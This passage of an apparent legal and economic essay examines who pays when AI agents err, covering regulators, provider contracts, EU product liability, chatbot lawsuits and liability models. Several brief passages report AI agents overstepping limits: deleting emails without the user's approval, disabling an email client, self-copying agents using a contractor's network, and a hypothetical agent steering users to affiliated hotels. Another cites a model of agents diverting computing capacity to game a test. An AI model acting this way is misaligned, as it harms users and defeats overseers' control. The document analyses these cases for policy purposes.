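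In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center objects on different grounds, accusing the FTC of falsely treating any attempt to remove bias from an AI system as a loss of accuracy.

The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would not bind courts. If the FTC adopts the policy as proposed, the policy will give model providers a reason to be open about what they train their systems to do, and to report error rates honestly if they publish any, but hardly any reason to reduce errors.

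### Britain's rules for businesses that use agents

The CMA considers agent failures from the customer's point of view. Since a business is as responsible for its agent as for an employee, the CMA has little reason to ask whether a wrong answer came from a hallucination or a design choice. Its March 2026 guidance reads more like practical advice on running an agent than a theory of deception.

Before launch, the business should give the agent the data and prompts it needs to respect customers' statutory rights and contract terms. It should also test the agent's performance and fix any problems the tests reveal. A business that buys its agent from a supplier has to check that the supplier has done this, and may break the law if it fails to check. The business should tell customers they are dealing with an AI if this might affect their decisions, and should not exaggerate what the agent can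 do.

After launch, the CMA expects businesses to have people review the agent regularly and to correct problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. Some of the CMA's examples concern actions as well as answers. An agent that handles refunds must apply the right time limits and amounts, and one that finds the cheapest deals must return deals that match the customer's request, with any limits on its search clearly disclosed.

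A first violation can bring a much larger penalty in the UK than in America. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can decide that a business has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court first. A shop with a turnover of £20 million could be fined up to £2 million for a first violation. That could change how much the shop is willing to spend on its agent, if it sees a real chance of being fined.

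That chance is hard to judge because the guidance mentions no case against a business over an AI agent. Unless the CMA has brought one since, nobody knows how it would set the fine or how much weight it would give to careful testing. The emphasis on quick correction suggests that a business that finds and fixes its own mistakes will fare better than one that waits for complaints. If the CMA enforces the guidance that way, it will reward accurate answers and also monitoring and human intervention, which make agents easier to control.

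### Italy's hallucination cases

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has gone further than the FTC or the CMA in treating hallucinations as a consumer problem. It investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek, the French company Mistral, and the Turkish company behind NOVA AI, which gives users access to several chatbots. All three offered AI systems to the public, so these cases concern chatbot providers rather than shops or airlines that use chatbots.

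The authority alleged that DeepSeek had not adequately informed users that its replies could be false. The advertising lawyers' network GALA reports that DeepSeek had shown users only a generic notice that they were dealing with an AI and that its replies were "for reference only". The notice was not in Italian. The authority contended that Italian users might therefore rely on false information without knowing the risk. DeepSeek replied that no developer has found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that it was already exercising the required diligence.

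The authority closed the DeepSeek case on 16 December 2025 and announced the outcome of all three cases on 30 April 2026. It accepted commitments from the companies, made no finding of infringement and imposed no fines. The commitments, as the Italian Competition Authority (2026) and GALA describe them, consist mostly of warnings.

| Company | Warnings and information | Technical work |
|---|---|---|
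| DeepSeek | A permanent banner in Italian below the prompt box, telling users to verify answers and linking to the terms; a banner on the registration page; an extra banner in conversations about sensitive topics such as law, medicine or finance; terms and conditions in Italian | More careful filtering of training data; further training on specialised questions and answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs; live access to outside information, with priority for reputable sources |
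| Mistral | A permanent warning in Italian below the chat window; clearer warnings before purchase or registration | None announced |
| NOVA AI | The same kinds of warning as Mistral; an explanation that the service is a single interface to several chatbots and does not combine or process their answers | None announced |

DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its commitments. GALA thinks the authority particularly appreciated the technical ones, because they address the cause of the problem. It is unclear how much these added, since DeepSeek had told the authority that it was already improving its training data and letting its models consult outside sources, which resembles part of the promised work. GALA mentions no error rate that the company has to reach. A regulator can easily verify a banner by opening the website, but needs a benchmark and repeated tests to verify that hallucinations have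 fallen.

The warnings may help some users, especially those who could not read the old notice. But if people accept AI answers without checking them as often as the FTC believes, a permanent line of text below the chat window probably won't change much. It could also weaken users' private claims, and the investigation would then have shifted some of the cost of errors to users.

Italy's communications authority may yet take a different view. When the competition authority asked for its opinion on DeepSeek, it declined because it thought the service might be an intermediary under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces. It reserved the right to act against DeepSeek under that law. The competition authority disagreed, pointing out that DeepSeek's search function is optional and that with search off, the model writes its reply without consulting any websites. Google and the Munich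 publisher had much the same argument about whether generated text belongs to the company or to its sources.

### State attorneys general

American states have their own laws against unfair and deceptive practices, which their attorneys general enforce. *AMG Capital* does not limit these laws, and many of them allow penalties for a first violation. California's unfair-competition law, for example, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If fifty customers each lost $200 and a court counted each loss as a separate violation, the shop could owe up to $125,000 in penalties for $10,000 of harm.

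In July 2025 Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used AI models to help decide who could borrow and on what terms. Campbell alleged that Earnest had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the models from putting Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also agreed to set up a system of written policies and testing for its AI models. The models scored loan applications and did not chat with customers or act on their behalf. The case is otherwise close to what a careless deployer should fear, because Earnest used the AI in its own business, the complaint was about the system's decisions, and the settlement covered the company's testing as well as its wording.

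Other state actions have concerned chatbots that talk to vulnerable people. In December 2025 a group of attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbot responses that had allegedly caused harm. They proposed safeguards, including warnings and notifications about such responses, and asked the companies to reply to the Pennsylvania and New Jersey offices, according to the law firm Wiley's newsletter *Consumer Protection Download* (2025). Such a letter carries no direct penalty, but it makes it difficult for the recipients to claim later that they did not know of the danger. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, partly under the state's consumer-protection law. He alleged that the company's chatbots had encouraged self-harm among children.

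Colorado's revised AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that violations will count as deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $20,000 each. The FTC believes the law could make developers liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of AI, and that developers might secretly distort their systems' answers to avoid that liability. In its July proposal, the FTC therefore asserts that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with Section 5.

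Sayyed thinks this argument defeats itself, because the FTC itself says that a company does not deceive anyone if it discloses its design goals clearly enough. A developer could therefore adjust its system to satisfy Colorado, tell users that it had done so, and comply with both laws. Courts would make the final decision, and they give little weight to views on the question that an agency announces in a non-binding statement. Until a court rules, a company that operates in Colorado has to plan for penalties that the FTC says the state may have no right to impose.

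## How responsibility is divided between deployer, model provider and user

Once the clothing shop has paid for its agent's mistake, it may try to recover the money from the company that built the model, but the contract between them will usually prevent that.

### What the shop can recover from its model provider

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that build products on its Claude models. The terms require these businesses to judge whether Claude's outputs suit their purpose and where a human should review them. Anthropic does not promise that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free", so it would probably not be in breach if a shop's Claude-based agent invented a returns policy. If the shop could show some other breach, it could recover at most the fees it had paid in the previous twelve months, and nothing for indirect losses such as lost profits.

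Suppose a shop spent $3,000 on the model in a year, and its agent promised late refunds to 500 customers, which the shop had to pay at a total of $100,000. The cap would limit the shop's claim against the model provider to $3,000, or 3% of its loss. If the provider hadn't broken a promise to the shop, the shop would probably get nothing.

The contract also contains indemnities, which are promises to defend the other side against certain claims and pay what they cost. Anthropic's indemnity covers only claims that the service or its outputs infringe someone's intellectual property. If an artist sues the shop because the agent copied a drawing, Anthropic may have to defend the shop and pay the costs, but it has no such duty when a customer sues over a coat. The shop indemnifies Anthropic against claims related to data that the shop or its customers submit, and to uses that break Anthropic's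 policies. The twelve-month cap does not apply to either side's indemnity, so a claim against Anthropic that the shop has to cover could cost the shop far more than it pays for the model.

OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement is similar. It makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the applications the customer builds. If the coat's buyer sued OpenAI instead of the shop, the shop might have to pay OpenAI's legal fees as well as any damages. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, found a twelve-month cap in the version dated 1 January 2026 too, and that version was still in force in October.

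Anthropic also requires businesses to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. A shop that uses Claude therefore has a contractual duty to put a warning under the chat window, even if it doubts the warning is useful. A large retailer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small shop on the standard terms has little choice.

These contracts do not bind the customer, so she could sue the provider in tort. She would struggle to recover $200, because courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence unless the two sides had a close relationship. Air Canada had such a relationship with Moffatt, but a model provider seldom has one with its customers' customers. The provider therefore usually pays no damages for an ordinary financial mistake. The shop bears the loss, or the customer does if the shop's warning protects the shop.

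### Europe's new product liability rules

A provider's terms offer less protection when its software injures someone, because victims can bring a product liability claim without a contract with the manufacturer. Lawyers long disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the EU's 1985 product liability directive. The revised directive, (EU) 2024/2853, expressly includes software, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats AI system developers as manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so older products remain under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

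The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component, such as the AI model inside a home robot. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A business that only uses an agent is not a manufacturer, but it may become one by putting its own name on the product or substantially modifying it. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. No contract can limit the victim's rights, so a twelve-month cap would affect only how the companies split the cost.

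The directive covers three kinds of harm to individuals:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

Victims can also recover financial losses that follow from one of these harms, such as wages lost after an injury, but not a financial loss on its own. Moffatt paid C$650.88 too much for flights but suffered no injury and lost no property or data, so the directive would not have helped. It would not help the customer with the coat either.

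Some failures of AI agents could qualify. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) mentions a Meta security researcher whose agent deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. The permanent loss of private emails would count as destroyed data. But her agent was built with OpenClaw, which is open-source, and the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

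Victims often cannot see how an AI system works, so the directive makes defects easier to prove. A victim who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can get a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, which gives it a reason to test its systems and keep the results. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may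 remove this defence. The defence would be hard to use for hallucinations because they are already well known.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused the system's output. National fault-based rules can cover purely financial losses, so the law might have helped some people whom the product directive leaves out. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement, and it did so later that year.

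### Chatbots as defective products in American courts

American courts have traditionally been reluctant to apply product liability to software, and especially to the information or ideas it conveys. Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers have tested that reluctance.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, died by suicide. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, where they had earlier worked on similar technology. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

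Conway also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker. Google had not run the app, so the ruling suggests that a company further up the supply chain may be liable to users it never dealt with. But Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no jury heard them. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's preliminary view, although later claimants can cite it.

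In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their sixteen-year-old son Adam to kill himself. They accuse OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn of the product's dangers, and negligence. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing safeguards. OpenAI was both model provider and deployer, so it had no other company to blame and blamed the user instead. The case was still pending in early 2026, and no court had ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product under California law. OpenAI had meanwhile changed how ChatGPT treats minors.

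Even if a chatbot is a product, the claimant has to show that it was defective. American law generally applies strict liability to manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, such as a crack in one bottle from a batch. For a design defect, the claimant often has to show that a safer design was reasonably available, which is closer to proving negligence. AI models do not fit this distinction well, because a model can hallucinate while working as its developer built it. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would bring model providers closer to strict liability, but a court might see a design defect instead, because the provider chose the data deliberately and every copy of the model shares the flaw.

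### When the customer's own agent buys the wrong thing

So far the agent has worked for the shop. Suppose the customer now asks her own shopping agent to buy a replacement coat, and it orders ten.

When an AI agent places an order, its user is probably bound by the contract, even if no human reviews the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats software as a tool of the person who uses it. Every US state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

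The Act allows some buyers to cancel after a mistake. Illinois's version of the rule, *815 ILCS 333/10*, lets an individual cancel if she made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent and the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. A customer who accidentally types "10" into the shop's ordering system could cancel if the system never asked her to confirm. She would have to notify the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return the coats, and not have used or benefited from them.

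Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets the rule more broadly, as a way for people to get out of purchases that agents make for them. That seems too generous, because the rule's wording covers an individual's own mistake when dealing with someone else's agent. The official comment on the Act leaves the software's errors to the contract and the ordinary law of mistake. Under that law, the customer would usually have to show that the shop had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the sale would be unconscionable. An order for ten identical coats might give the shop reason to suspect a mistake, but an order for one coat in the wrong colour would not.

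The rule gives sellers a direct incentive to make their systems easier to control. A seller can prevent cancellations by adding a confirmation screen, but cannot avoid the rule through its terms and conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that companies offering shopping agents also use confirmation prompts, alerts and purchase limits, partly because of this rule. It says this is one reason many of these agents still do not act fully on their own.

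If the sale stands, the customer may try to get her money back through her bank or card company. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) argues that the law here is largely settled. If she gave the agent her debit-card details, federal law presumes that its payments are authorised, even if the agent exceeds her instructions. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* broadly defines what a consumer might hand over, including PINs and other means of starting a payment. But the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, concluded after a symposium with technology companies, merchants and consumer advocates that existing protections have "an uncertain application to agentic payments".

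A credit card gives her a better chance, because she can dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, Goodwin notes, the merchant usually bears the loss. A merchant with too many reversed payments can also face penalties or lose its card-processing service. The merchant may have done nothing wrong and cannot fix the customer's agent. It can make its terms clearer. A large merchant can also make the agent's provider accept the risk by contract, but a small one probably can't.

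The customer could also claim against the company that provides her agent. Goodwin considers this question unresolved, citing the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection. The ticket meets every instruction, but the traveller has to clear customs and check her bags again in that hour. She never said she needed enough time to catch the second flight, because she thought it was obvious. A court would have to consider what she asked for, what the agent recorded and what she approved.

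Providers have written their terms to put this risk on users. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of its agentic features "responsible for transactions made on your behalf" and require them to provide suitable oversight. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* reports that Target does not guarantee that its shopping agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". A purchase stands even if the agent misunderstood the customer, who can still return it under the usual policy. Futurism's *Damaged Goods* reports that Walmart's terms also warn that its assistant may misunderstand what a customer types. Courts might refuse to enforce a term that makes users liable for every error, but a generous returns policy will keep many of these disputes out of court.

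Card networks may do more than the courts to make payment agents controllable. Goodwin explains that Visa requires companies offering agentic payments to register, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records. A company that follows these rules can probably avoid network fines, but its customers can still sue it.

### A duty of loyalty

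An agent can also buy the wrong thing because its provider profits from the purchase. Genasci Smith and her co-authors imagine an AI travel agent that books an expensive hotel affiliated with its provider and never mentions cheaper hotels with better reviews. Each customer loses little and does not see the hotels the agent passed over, so she is unlikely to complain.

The law already forbids this conduct in some relationships. Lawyers, for example, must put their clients' interests before their own. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, suggest that a company operating a shopping agent might already owe its customers a similar duty. The software cannot be the customer's legal agent, but the company behind it might be, especially if its terms and the way the customer set up the software support that reading. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts will agree,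 because legal agency requires the customer to control what the company does. They want Congress to create the duty by statute, starting with sectors such as finance and healthcare.

Their proposal would impose four obligations on developers and deployers:

1. They must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's choices, such as referral fees.
2. They must not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
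3. They may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. They must get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

The paper argues that disclosure alone would not be enough, because users rarely have the time or knowledge to evaluate it. It also argues that private lawsuits would probably not enforce the duty adequately, and proposes that companies report harmful incidents to the FTC.

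Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026 and now before a Senate committee, would impose similar duties on providers of agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, providers would have to avoid self-dealing, keep auditable records and exercise the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The FTC could seek substantial civil penalties. But the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation.

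A duty of loyalty would not solve that problem either, because most mistaken purchases are not disloyal. An agent that orders ten coats by accident favours no one, unless its provider earns a commission on each coat. The duty of care in Warner's bill is more relevant, but the customer could still bear the loss if the provider had been careful.

### Whether the deployer or the provider should pay

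The best argument for making the deployer pay is that it decides what the agent is for. The shop chose to let its agent discuss refunds, and it could have sent every refund request made after thirty days to an employee. The model provider did not know the shop's returns policy. The deployer can also see its customers' complaints, and it profits from replacing staff with an agent.

Deployer liability is also easier to administer, because a customer who can sue the shop for everything its agent does doesn't have to work out which company behind the agent was responsible. That can be difficult. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a household assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection and works with agents from several other companies. Months later, the FBI discovers that the network has been using a defense contractor's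 connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one approved the plan. The paper proposes that AI agents act through special corporations with human owners, with a digital certificate attached to every action so that someone can be held responsible.

However, the deployer controls only some of the causes of a failure. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts and access to their own computers, and often tried to break them. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client to protect confidential information, without properly checking that the information was gone. The agent's owner could have supplied a deletion tool or restricted the agent's permissions, but only the model provider could have trained the model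 to respond more proportionately.

The main argument for holding the model provider liable is that it can correct faults in the model, which a deployer usually cannot. A shop that deploys an agent can write better instructions or filter the output, but if a thousand shops use the same model, each may have to work around a fault that the provider could fix once for all of them. Small deployers may also be unable to test an agent properly or pay for a large loss.

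Provider liability might also help the people who can fix a model learn about its failures, because a lawsuit would bring those failures to the provider's attention. Anthropic's terms bar it from training on its business customers' data, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement does the same unless the customer agrees. These are sensible privacy protections, but they mean a provider may learn little from a deployer's failures unless the deployer reports them.

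The objection is that the provider would then pay for decisions it did not make. If a shop let an agent issue unlimited refunds against the provider's advice, the provider would bear the cost and recover it by raising prices, including for careful shops. It might also refuse to supply small businesses whose safeguards it could not check. Economic models of upstream liability depend heavily on which company can prevent the harm more cheaply, and for agents this varies by failure. The shop is better placed to prevent excessive permissions, and the provider to prevent persistent hallucinations.

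Users usually have even less control. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in their care. Someone who sets her own agent's spending limit is like the driver, and it is reasonable to expect some care from her. The clothing shop's customer is closer to the patient, since she cannot see or change the agent's permissions.

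Making the deployer and the model provider jointly liable would protect customers without forcing them to work out which company was at fault. Whether it would also lead the provider to improve its model depends on the companies' contract. If the deployer has agreed to indemnify the provider, the provider can pass its share of the damages back to the deployer and has little more reason to fix the model than before.

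## How an expected penalty becomes spending on safety

When the clothing shop's agent wrongly promises a refund, the shop will usually bear the cost. How much it spends to prevent the next wrong promise depends on what it expects to pay and what prevention costs. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the usual economic model of this decision. A firm spends *x* on care, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident that causes harm *h*. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

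*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

Suppose the shop's agent would wrongly promise 100 refunds a year, each for $200, if the shop did nothing to prevent it. These figures and the others in this table are invented.

| Yearly spending on care | Wrong promises | Customers' losses | Care plus losses | Shop's cost if it pays 30% of losses |
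|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| $2,000 | 50 | $10,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 |
| $4,000 | 30 | $6,000 | $10,000 | $5,800 |
| $6,000 | 22 | $4,400 | $10,400 | $7,320 |

The first $2,000 the shop spends on safety, perhaps for better instructions, prevents $10,000 of losses. Another $2,000, for employees to check unusual refunds, prevents $4,000. A further $2,000 would prevent only $1,600, so the shop should stop after spending $4,000. If strict liability makes it pay for every loss, it will choose to stop there, because its own costs will equal the total cost to society.

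### Negligence and the Hand formula

Under negligence, a court has to decide how much care was enough. The American judge Learned Hand (1947) expressed this test in algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a barge broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

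Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break loose, the injury *L* that would result, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who skips a precaution is liable if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Hand decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The case fits AI agents fairly well because the missing precaution was monitoring. An attendant probably couldn't have stopped the barge from breaking loose, but could have called for help.

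Economists apply the formula to one precaution at a time. The shop's employee checks cost $2,000 and prevent $4,000 of losses, so leaving them out would be negligent. The next $2,000 isn't worth spending, so a court should not require it. A shop that spends $4,000 is therefore not liable and gains nothing by spending more. If courts set the standard correctly and every victim files a claim, negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care.

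However, a court has to establish only the harm under strict liability, while negligence also requires it to work out what each precaution would have cost and prevented, and what the firm actually did. The court can't include in its standard any care that it can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror or, in the shop, perhaps how attentively an employee reads the agent's conversations. The log records that she opened the file, but not whether she read it. Careful reading therefore does little for the shop's legal position under negligence, but under strict liability it saves the shop whatever losses it prevents.

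### How much the firm uses its agent

Herbosch's point that a negligence rule may not stop a firm from running too many agents goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose that, at the best level of care, each refund request the shop's agent handles costs 40 cents in care and 60 cents in expected losses, however many it handles. Under strict liability, the shop will give the agent a request only if this saves more than $1 compared with using an employee. Under negligence, a shop that takes this much care isn't liable for the losses, so it pays only the 40 cents. It will therefore also give the agent requests that save it only 70 cents, even though each costs society $1.

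Courts could in principle ask whether the shop should have used an agent for so many requests, but they would need to know how much each request was worth to the shop. Strict liability avoids this problem, but American courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2019) agrees that the activity should be dangerous but rejects the requirement that it be uncommon, because that requirement exempts common dangers such as construction and the transmission of natural gas. A returns agent is hardly dangerous in this sense. But if courts keep the requirement, even a dangerous agent could escape strict liability once enough companies used it.

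### When the firm pays for only part of the harm

We have assumed so far that every victim claims, but Shavell points out that victims sue only if suing costs less than they lost. In his extreme example, spending $1 on care would cut the probability of an accident that costs the victim $100 from 100% to 1%. Because a lawsuit costs $200, the victim won't sue, so the injurer takes no care and the victim loses $100. If injurers expected victims to sue anyway, they would take care, and the total expected cost would fall to $4, including the occasional lawsuit.

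Victims have no reason to consider how the threat of a lawsuit affects other people's care, which can also lead to too many lawsuits. Shavell notes that car accidents account for about half of US tort litigation, although drivers may be careful mainly because they fear injury or prosecution rather than a lawsuit. For small losses from chatbots, too few claims seems the more likely problem. A cheap tribunal like the one Moffatt used makes more claims worth bringing.

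In the last column of the table, the shop's internalised share is 30%. Under strict liability, the first $2,000 of care still saves the shop $3,000, but the employee checks cost $2,000 and save it only $1,200, so it skips them. Its customers lose another $4,000 as a result.

Negligence would do better here because meeting the standard removes all of the shop's liability, while more care under strict liability removes only part of it. If the shop pays for the checks, it owes nothing to customers and its total cost is $4,000, compared with $5,000 if it skips them. This advantage disappears once the share falls below 20%, because the shop would then rather take no care and pay the few customers who claim. Negligence may also lower the share, since carelessness is expensive to prove.

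Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to verification, the work of checking what AI agents have done. In their model, each deployer keeps adding verification until

*κ*′(*v*) = *ϑ* × (1 − *τ*) × *L* × ∂*s*/∂*V*.

The left side is the cost of a little more verification, which rises with the amount the deployer already does. On the right, *ϑ* is the internalised share, and the remaining terms measure the harm that the extra verification prevents. That harm depends on how much work agents do (*L*), how badly aligned they are (1 − *τ*), and how much an increase in total verification effort (*V*) raises the share of their work that people can afford to check (*s*). Verification is at the best level for society when *ϑ* = 1. Any lower value gives too little verification, and verification disappears as *ϑ* approaches zero.

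This follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the paper doesn't estimate *ϑ* for any real company. Its predictions about where firms will verify are more informative. Catalini and colleagues expect deployers to hire expert checkers in fields such as healthcare and finance, where failures are expensive for the deployer, and to leave agents unchecked where harm is diffuse or enforcement is weak. They recommend strict liability, mandatory insurance and compulsory audit trails to raise the share.

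Even a firm that paid for all the harm it caused might do too little checking, because liability would not compensate it for helping its competitors. As Catalini and colleagues note, one deployer's checking produces tools and safety knowledge that other deployers can use.

A fine can make up for the deterrence lost when victims never claim. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) derives a sufficient condition for employees to check their work as carefully as society would want when their employer audits it for defects. The condition is that the probability of detection multiplied by the fine equals the damage from a defect. By the same reasoning, a regulator that catches one violation in ten has to set the fine at ten times the harm. It also has to measure the harm correctly and collect the fine, which it can't do if the firm can't pay.

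### An example with a million conversations

This example is invented except for the amounts per customer, which come from Moffatt's case. An airline's chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations a year and misleads 5,000 customers, who lose C$650.88 each, or C$3.25 million in total. Only one in 200 of them files a claim. Each of these 25 customers recovers C$812.02, including interest and fees, so the airline pays about C$20,300. Its internalised share, which is what it pays divided by what its customers lose, is about 0.6%.

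The airline could halve the errors with a repair that costs C$500,000 a year. The repair would save customers C$1.63 million, more than three times its cost, but it would save the airline C$10,150. Even if the repair eliminated the airline's liability, the airline would save only C$20,300. Under either liability rule, a profit-seeking airline won't make the repair just to avoid claims.

More claims would help, but about one in four misled customers would have to claim before the repair paid for itself. A regulator could do more. If the repair also halves the chance of a fine, it pays for itself once the expected fine reaches about C$980,000 a year, such as a 10% chance of a C$9.8 million fine or a 1% chance of a C$98 million one. Britain's CMA could fine a business with a turnover of C$98 million the equivalent of C$9.8 million, but the FTC usually couldn't collect anything for a first violation.

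The threshold depends heavily on how much the repair reduces the chance of a fine and how long the repair lasts. A regulator might be almost as likely to fine an airline that misleads 2,500 people as one that misleads 5,000. If the repair cut the chance of a fine by only a tenth, the expected fine would have to be about C$4.9 million. But if the airline could pay C$500,000 once for a repair that lasted five years, an expected fine of about C$180,000 a year would be enough.

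### Cheaper responses

The repair also has to compete with other ways of reducing the airline's costs. Some of them protect customers too.

**Warnings.** Suppose a notice under the chat window costs C$1,000 and stops half the claims, because customers either give up or lose. It saves the airline C$10,150, the same as the repair. For claims that depend on whether the customer reasonably trusted the chatbot, a warning will therefore be a better investment for the airline than a repair, unless the repair is very cheap. The warning protects customers only if it leads them to check the answer. It is also much less useful to the airline if a regulator considers the harm and ignores the notice.

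**Settlement.** The airline could refund C$650.88 as soon as a customer complains, which would save about C$4,000 a year in interest and fees on 25 claims. If all 25 customers accepted a C$200 coupon like the one Air Canada offered Moffatt, the coupons would cost the airline only C$5,000. Settlement is cheaper than repair while few customers complain. If a reputation for easy refunds led more customers to complain, the repair would become cheaper once about three in ten misled customers received full refunds.

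**Narrower use.** Suppose 20,000 of the conversations are about refunds after travel and cause half the errors. Having employees handle them at C$6 each would cost C$120,000. If the employees made no such mistakes, this would prevent as much harm as the repair at less than a quarter of the price. It is better for society as well, but claims alone still wouldn't make it worthwhile for the airline without an expected fine of about C$220,000 a year, again assuming the chance of a fine halves. Narrower use works best when the errors are concentrated in questions the airline can recognise in advance, because otherwise it doesn't know which conversations to hand over.

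**Withdrawal.** Suppose the expected fine is C$1.2 million a year. Leaving the chatbot unrepaired then costs the airline about C$1.22 million a year, and repairing it costs C$1.11 million. If the chatbot saves only C$700,000 a year in staff costs, the airline will switch it off. That may well be right for society, because the repaired chatbot would still cost customers C$1.63 million a year, although employees would make some mistakes too. Without the fine, the airline would keep the chatbot running even if it saved only C$21,000 a year.

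### Reputation and other market motives

A misled customer who never files a claim may still stop flying with the airline. The repair prevents 2,500 errors, so it would pay for itself without any fine if each error cost the airline an average of C$196 in future profit. That would happen if, for example, one misled customer in five left and each would have brought in C$980 in profit. In this example, the airline could easily lose more from damage to its reputation than from claims.

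But customers will leave only if they discover that the chatbot misled them and have another airline to switch to. Publicity is also a poor measure of harm. Moffatt's claim became famous over C$812.02, while most errors are never reported in the news. A firm that worries mainly about its reputation may put more effort into preventing embarrassing errors than common ones.

Firms also have a reason to control agents that waste their resources. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models agents that divert computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test. As more agents do this, useful AI work becomes scarcer and more valuable, which discourages further diversion by agents that care partly about the firm's profit. But diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, and each owner ignores its own contribution to that risk.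 Pinter finds that spending more on verification does not necessarily make people better off if firms keep the same AI capacity. If all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can help.

### When the model provider is liable too

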